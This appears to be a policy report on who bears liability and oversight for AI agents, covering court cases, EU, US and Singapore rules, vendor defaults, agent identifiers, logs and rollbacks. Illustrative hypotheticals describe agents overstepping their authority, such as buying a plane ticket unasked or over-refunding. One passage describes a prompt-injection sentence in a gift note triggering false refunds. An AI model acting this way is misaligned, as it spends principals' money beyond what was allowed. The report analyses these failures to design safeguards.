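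The case is a limited guide. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot only gave information, and Air Canada didn't produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on. But the reasoning applies at least as strongly to an agent that can act. If the shop's agent tells a customer to throw away her cracked kettle because her refund is on its way, the shop will struggle to blame the agent when she no longer has the kettle as evidence.

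California has a similar rule. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law covers vendors as well as the shop. The injured person still has to prove her claim, and defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another company was at fault. The shop could therefore blame a bug in its vendor's platform, but it couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own.

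American contract law covered automated dealings long before language models existed. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviews what they do. A shop therefore can't escape a promise just because its software made it, but it can still rely on ordinary defences. For example, a customer who tricks the agent into promising $400 for a $40 kettle, or who can see that the figure is an obvious mistake, has a weak claim to the money.

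(The word "agent" means something else in law. A legal agent is a person or company that acts on someone's behalf. The *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.)

This legal meaning matters in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California that is closer to the screening agent. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's software, which many employers use to process applications, discriminated against him by race, age and disability. In July 2024 the judge let part of the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software took part in hiring decisions and didn't just apply the employers' criteria mechanically. In May 2025 she gave preliminary permission for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

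Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, but if the theory holds, applicants will be able to sue the seller of a screening agent directly. The theory would be harder to extend to a framework's maintainers, because they take no part in rejecting applicants.

### Guidance from Singapore and NIST

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It has no legal force, but it is much more specific about agents than the AI Act. It recommends that organisations deploying agents limit the agents' tools and permissions from the start, decide when a person must approve an action, test and monitor the agents, and give users the information and training they need. It also recommends requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and checking that human oversight works.

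Model developers, platform vendors and tool makers each control part of an agent, so the framework advises organisations to agree with them who is responsible for what, including through contracts. Under the framework, the organisation that deploys the agent stays accountable for it. To follow the framework, the shop would need to put limits and approval points on its refund agent, which the AI Act doesn't require.

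The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies and researchers how to secure agents. In February NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols and security research, and published a concept paper on how to identify agents and control what they are authorised to do. Those documents don't assign duties to vendors or developers. Any standards that follow could still affect court cases, because lawyers often use standards to argue over whether a company took reasonable care.

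### What a contract can and can't shift

Vendors' licences and shared responsibility pages, such as LangChain's, make the developer responsible for nearly everything an agent does. These terms are often enforceable between the vendor and the developer, but they generally don't bind a customer or an applicant who never agreed to them.

Suppose a fault in a paid platform causes the refund agent to send a customer's new address to a former partner, and she wins €5,000 in compensation from the shop. The platform's contract limits the vendor's liability to the past year's fees, which were €600. That limit doesn't reduce what the shop owes the customer, so the shop pays her €5,000, recovers at most €600 from the vendor, and bears at least €4,400 itself.

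Contracts can also shift a loss in the other direction. If the shop has promised to indemnify the vendor and the shop's customer successfully sues the vendor, the vendor can recover the loss from the shop, but only as much as the shop can pay. If the shop goes bankrupt, the vendor bears the loss, so even a vendor with a one-sided contract has some reason to care how its own customers set up their agents.

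The shop does have a contract with its customers, so it could try to protect itself in the terms. But EU law makes unfair terms in consumer contracts unenforceable, and the Product Liability Directive doesn't let a manufacturer exclude or limit its liability to an injured person by contract. A notice can still help in some disputes. If the chat window clearly told customers that refunds above €100 weren't final until a manager confirmed them, it would be less reasonable for a customer to rely on the agent's promise of €400. A general warning that AI can make mistakes would help much less, because the shop is inviting customers to use the agent to settle their complaints.

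Contracts also usually can't change who owes duties to a regulator. The AI Act identifies the provider mainly by what a company does, so a vendor's terms can't turn the builder of a screening agent into a user. When a company puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, however, the Act lets the parties allocate those duties by contract.

### Do agents leave a gap in liability?

Legal scholars disagree about how well existing law handles agents. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that courts can hold the people and companies behind an AI system to objective standards of behaviour, such as reasonable care, without deciding what the system intended. On this view, a court considering the refund agent would ask whether the shop set sensible limits and tested them.

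Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, is less confident. He finds the law and economics of human agents useful for identifying the problems, but doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law*, adds that liability rules usually assume clearly defined roles, which adaptive and decentralised systems can blur.

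They disagree partly because they have different cases in mind. When one shop runs one refund agent, it is easy to identify who is responsible. It is harder with the screening agent, because the model provider, the platform and the shop may each have contributed to a biased ranking. A rejected applicant can't see the traces, the contracts or the other applications. Even if she has a legal right not to suffer discrimination, she may be unable to show that the agent treated her differently, or which company caused it.

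The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make evidence easier to obtain in fault-based claims, but abandoned it in 2025. The Product Liability Directive has disclosure rules, but it doesn't cover the applicant's loss. The AI Act's logging duties may help her once they apply in December 2027, if a court or regulator can obtain the logs. Until then, the evidence may depend on whether the shop chose to record the agent's decisions and how soon it deleted the records.

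## Should vendors carry more of the oversight?

Hosted platforms and the makers of ready-made tools could reasonably carry more of the oversight than they do now, because they can recognise a tool that spends money and stop it. Framework maintainers can do less, since they rarely see the agents that developers build with their code. People who write about this disagree over how much of the work should move away from the developer, and whether it should go to vendors or to systems that many companies share. (The shop's figures are again illustrative.)

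### The case for leaving it to developers

Microsoft shipped its framework without limits on the grounds that only the developer knows what is reasonable. In a 2023 OpenAI white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues gave this view some support. They call whoever builds and operates the system around a model the "system deployer", and observe that deployers often know more about the particular use than the model's developer or even the user. Unlike anyone at LangChain, the shop knows that it pays $10 for a dented lid and nothing when a customer changes their mind.

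This leaves a small firm with a lot of work. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) lists a minimal set of 14 governance measures for small and medium-sized companies, including a register of agents, a business owner and a technical owner for each agent, escalation rules and a kill switch. If each measure took half a day, the firm would need seven working days, while Toyota's engineer deployed an agent in four days.

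In their white paper, Shavit and colleagues don't assign all the responsibility to the developer. They imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have made the purchases herself, and the airline could have insisted on a person's consent, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues propose placing accountability where it reduces harm most efficiently, and making sure that at least one person or company answers for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated.

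By that standard, knowing the business is only one consideration. If a thousand shops use the same payment connector, its maker can mark "issue refund" once as a tool that spends money, so that each shop's developers don't have to remember to do it.

In the white paper, Shavit and colleagues also treat a platform and the company that builds on it as sharing the deployer's role. But they leave open how the two should divide the duties, the question that matters most to a company using a hosted platform.

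### Safer defaults

Vendors could turn on several restrictions by default, such as approval requirements, time-outs, isolation and spending limits. Shavit and colleagues discuss the first three as good practice for deployers, and the same reasoning supports spending limits.

| Default | What it would do for the refund agent | Who could set it | Main cost | Failure it would limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
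| Approval for irreversible actions | Hold every refund until the shop chooses a threshold | Platform or connector maker | A reviewer's time | One refund of $400 for a $40 kettle |
| Spending limit | Stop at a daily total until the shop raises it | Payment company | Honest refunds stop on a busy day | An agent that repeats the same refund |
| Time-out | Stop the agent after a set period until a person renews it | Framework or platform | Interrupted long jobs | A forgotten prototype that still works |
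| Isolation | Run code without keys or network access | Platform | Computing, and setting up exceptions | A script that sends the customer list away |

Model providers could also add a default. Shavit and colleagues suggest that a model should assume, unless told otherwise, that users would prefer it not to spend their money. This default would help with vague requests but not with prompt injection.

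One objection to strict defaults is that developers will turn them off, as experienced Claude Code users often did with its approval prompts. If a vendor required approval for every tool, developers would probably turn that off too.

Even so, a default that many people turn off can be worth having. Suppose 600 of the thousand shops would set a refund limit on their own, and the connector's maker requires approval by default. If half of the other 400 turn it off, the default protects 200 shops that would otherwise have no protection. It does net harm only if more than 200 of the careful shops get so annoyed that they abandon their own limits. Vendors can make that unlikely by keeping the requirement narrow. A developer who is tired of approving order lookups should be able to exempt them without also exempting refunds, and a blanket exemption could expire after a day.

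Commercial pressure is harder to deal with. Shavit and colleagues estimate that monitoring an agent with the same model that runs it could double the cost of running models, so deployers who compete on price will be tempted to skimp on monitoring. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, also doubt that the market will supply enough oversight, because AI companies may hesitate to let users restrict activities that earn the companies money, such as financial transactions. A framework that doesn't start until the developer has labelled every tool will also look worse in a five-minute demonstration than one that runs immediately. Vendors would find strict defaults easier to adopt if their competitors adopted them too.

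### Identifiers for agents

Some researchers would add oversight systems outside any single product. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, setting out options and risks without calling for immediate adoption. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) goes further and asks governments to support standards under which agents identify themselves and the developer accountable for them.

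Suppose a customer sends her own agent to claim a refund from the shop. An identifier could work like this:

1. The platform that runs her agent attaches an identifier to its messages. The identifier can link to an "agent card", which describes the underlying system, what this particular agent may do and who is responsible for it.
2. The shop checks that the identifier is genuine. This takes cryptography and an organisation that vouches for valid identifiers, as certificate authorities do for websites.
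3. The shop decides what to accept. It might handle a $10 claim from an anonymous agent but refuse a $300 one.
4. If the agent turns out to have filed 300 false claims, the shop reports the identifier, and the platform finds the account and suspends it.

Shavit and colleagues would keep identification optional and let companies demand it for high-stakes dealings, such as those involving payments or private data.

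Identifiers help when nobody knows who is behind an agent. They do little about an overpayment by the shop's own agent, because the payment company already knows whose key the agent uses. But they can help inside a company. *The Integrator Advantage* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell people's actions from agents' actions. If the refund agent uses a clerk's login, the order system will record that the clerk changed a customer's address. *The Integrator Advantage* therefore recommends against running a production agent through a shared account or permanently under a person's identity.

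The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues describes how attackers could steal identifiers, or use leaked records of an agent's activity to work out which agents are worth attacking and which websites to booby-trap. An identifier is also useless until other companies recognise it, whereas an approval gate or a way to undo payments helps a firm even if no other firm has one. A firm with little money should therefore buy the approval gate first.

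Recognition across companies is still a long way off. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards and products, found no technical standard that covers delegation all the way from giving an agent authority to taking it away.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents without registering them all in advance. An investigator plants distinctive text, called a canary, where the unknown agent will read it, and the agent's vendor then searches its records for the session that contains the canary. In the paper's experiments, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them. For hostile users, the paper proposes canaries that depend on meaning instead of exact wording, so that filtering them out also makes the agent worse at its task. Tracing agents this way exposes less about ordinary users than a permanent identifier would, but the vendor has to keep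 searchable records of what its customers' agents read. The method can't trace someone who runs an open model on their own computer, because no vendor has a record of the session.

### Logs, incident reports and reversals

Chan and colleagues (2024) propose that both the deployer and the tool provider keep activity logs, so that each log could expose gaps in the other. The main drawbacks are storage demands and privacy risks. Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that agents can produce detailed records automatically, which makes their actions in some ways easier to follow than a person's.

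Real-time monitoring can avoid some of the loss of privacy because nobody has to store the logs. A platform could check each refund as it happens, block it if it breaks a clear rule and keep none of the text. This works well for rules such as spending caps, but much less well for harm that becomes visible only over months, such as a hiring agent gradually excluding older applicants.

Incident reporting addresses a different failure, in which no single victim sees enough to recognise an attack. Suppose the same sentence in a gift note causes agents at five shops to each wrongly refund $360. Each shop sees one odd refund and has no reason to publish it. If all five reported it to one organisation, that organisation could recognise an attack and warn everyone else the same day. Vendors' existing channels for reporting security flaws exclude many such cases.

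In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest keeping incident reports confidential, as in aviation, so that companies can report without fearing for their reputations. They also expect that holding anyone accountable for incidents will take some government involvement. Whoever runs the reporting system will have to pay for staff or software to filter out false reports, which agents can write convincingly and in bulk.

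The same paper proposes rollbacks, which are standard ways to void what an agent has done, much as banks already reverse fraudulent payments. But a shop that can easily recover its money has less reason to supervise its agent, and the bank bears the cost. If this protection were sold like insurance, with a premium and a deductible, the shop would still bear some of the loss.

Some of these proposals have progressed faster than others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats infrastructure for agents as a research priority and describes it as less mature at detecting and remedying harm. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) found that registering agents was becoming mainstream while enforcement remained disjointed.

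### Inventories and identities already on sale

The large cloud companies have started selling parts of this infrastructure. On 1 May, Microsoft (2026) began general sales of Agent 365, which lets a company see and control its agents in one place. AWS (2026) released a preview of its Agent Registry in April, and the registry became generally available in August. *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google's agent identities, registry and gateway were generally available by the end of July.

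| Product | What happens automatically | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent 365 | Agents built in Copilot Studio or Foundry get an identity and appear in Microsoft's administration pages | Connect other clouds, register some agents by hand, and buy licences for the controls |
| AWS Agent Registry | The registry can fetch an agent's description from its web address | Enter each agent or its address, and have a curator approve the entry |
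| Google's Agent Platform | Google says every agent gets a cryptographic identity and a place in the registry | Set the policies that the gateway enforces |

The entry for Microsoft's own builders relies partly on *Microsoft Launches Agent Management in the Entra Admin Center*, from Office 365 for IT Pros. Google's claims come from *Google Brings All Enterprise AI Agent Tools Under One Roof*, from PYMNTS.

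Cloud companies increasingly give agents identities by default, at least when the agents are built with their own tools, but they mostly don't turn on restrictions by default. Microsoft lets administrators with the right role view the inventory without a licence, but they need one to apply access policies. Approval in AWS's registry means a curator has accepted a catalogue entry. The curator doesn't see individual refunds, so an approved agent can still refund $400 for a $40 kettle.

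Agent 365 costs $15 a month for each person who manages agents or has agents work on their behalf. The shop would pay $30 a month for two managers, or $600 if 40 employees used agents. That is little compared with the cost of a few bad refunds, but the shop would pay more for the staff time needed to act on what the inventory shows.

Inventories also miss agents. When Agent 365 launched, Microsoft's search for agents on employees' own machines covered only Windows devices and began with one product, OpenClaw. It would have missed a forgotten LangChain prototype on a Linux server, the kind of agent that nobody has updated.

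### What frameworks and platforms can enforce

A framework's maintainers set its defaults, but they can't stop developers from changing them once the code is on the developers' own servers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its survey of governance tools. It concludes that built-in legal governance "depends on implementation" for frameworks such as LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, and it lists identity services separately.

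| | Framework on the shop's servers | Hosted platform |
|---|---|---|
| Require approval for refunds | On at installation, but the developer can remove it | The platform can refuse to pass on the call |
| Notice a burst of refunds | Only if the shop sends its records to the maintainers | Yes, for calls that pass through the platform |
| Suspend the agent | No | Yes |

A platform's control is also limited. If the shop's own application issues the refund, the platform can inspect the request but can't detect whether the application checked the price.

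Shavit and colleagues would like more than one party to be able to stop an agent. They mention automatic shutdowns, like the circuit breakers that halt a falling stock market. A platform could pause the shop's refund tool once refunds reached ten times their usual rate, even if nobody at the shop was awake. It would occasionally pause legitimate refunds the day after a big sale, so the contract should name someone who can restart the tool quickly. Shavit and colleagues also suggest that a company might bear some of the responsibility for significant ongoing harm it could have halted. Vendors have an obvious reason to resist accepting the power to stop an agent, since they may then have to explain why they didn't use it.

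Critics of stricter frameworks can fairly reply that anyone can edit open-source code. No framework default will stop someone who intends to cause harm. But defaults are meant to protect people like the newcomer who has never heard of prompt injection, and who is unlikely to open the source code and delete an approval step.

Teams that write their own agent loop, like most of those Pan and colleagues interviewed, leave a bigger gap. In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues propose tool providers as a second line of enforcement. A payment company could refuse large payments from agents without an identifier, or give every new key a low daily limit, whatever code the shop had written. An agent might avoid an identifier check by using the payment company's website as a person would, but a limit on the account would still apply. For the refund agent, the payment company is probably the best place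 for a strict default, because all the money passes through it.

### Privacy and concentration of power

Platforms that take on more oversight need to see more of what their customers do. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that a handful of companies supply most cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. If payment and booking services accepted only agents from approved platforms, users would also feel pressure to choose those platforms, even ones with intrusive logging or poor support for their language.

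When a vendor oversees a company's agents, the company may not be able to check what the vendor's staff do. Google offers logs that show when its staff access a customer's content, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list these logs as unavailable for configurations in Agent Registry, where a company can record its agents.

Chan and colleagues suggest collecting less information when the risk is lower, giving regulators only totals where those are enough, and starting with businesses and dangerous tools instead of personal use. They also favour voluntary standards, with free open-source software for adding identifiers, so that people who run their own agents aren't excluded.

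The strength of the privacy objection depends on the control. To enforce a spending limit, a platform needs only the amount of each refund, which the payment company already has. To judge whether a blender arrived broken, it would have to read the customer's message and look at photographs of her kitchen. Vendors could enforce spending limits with little loss of privacy, but judging damage claims is better left to the shop unless it chooses to buy that service.

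### Lessons from other software

Cloud storage is the closest comparison for a changed default. Since April 2023, AWS has blocked public access to new storage buckets unless the customer removes the block. Existing buckets kept their settings, so a fair test of the change would compare leaks from buckets created before and after it, not the total number of leaks. The comparison makes strict defaults look more effective than they would be for agents, because most companies never need to make a bucket public. Every shop with a refund agent needs it to issue refunds, so many more developers will have to change the agent's default settings, and some will loosen them too far.

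The spread of encrypted web connections (HTTPS) shows what can happen when the safe choice becomes easy. The non-profit Let's Encrypt gives websites the necessary certificates automatically and for free, and Chan and colleagues consider it instrumental in that spread. Browsers also began to flag sites without HTTPS, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. A framework could copy both changes by including a working approval step and showing a warning while a payment tool runs without one.

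Shared infrastructure can also lock in a bad design. Networks find routes across the internet with the Border Gateway Protocol, which lets any network claim a route without proof. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube at home and accidentally took it down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version of the protocol, partly because switching brings little benefit until enough others switch. An insecure identifier for agents could last just as long. A bad default in one framework is much easier to correct, since its maintainers can change it in the next release.

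Certification has the least encouraging history. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and often did none of the checks it claimed to do. According to research cited in a 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues, sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because the sites that most needed a seal were the most eager to buy one. A payment company that raised the spending limit for any agent with a safety certificate could likewise end up giving higher limits to the least trustworthy agents.
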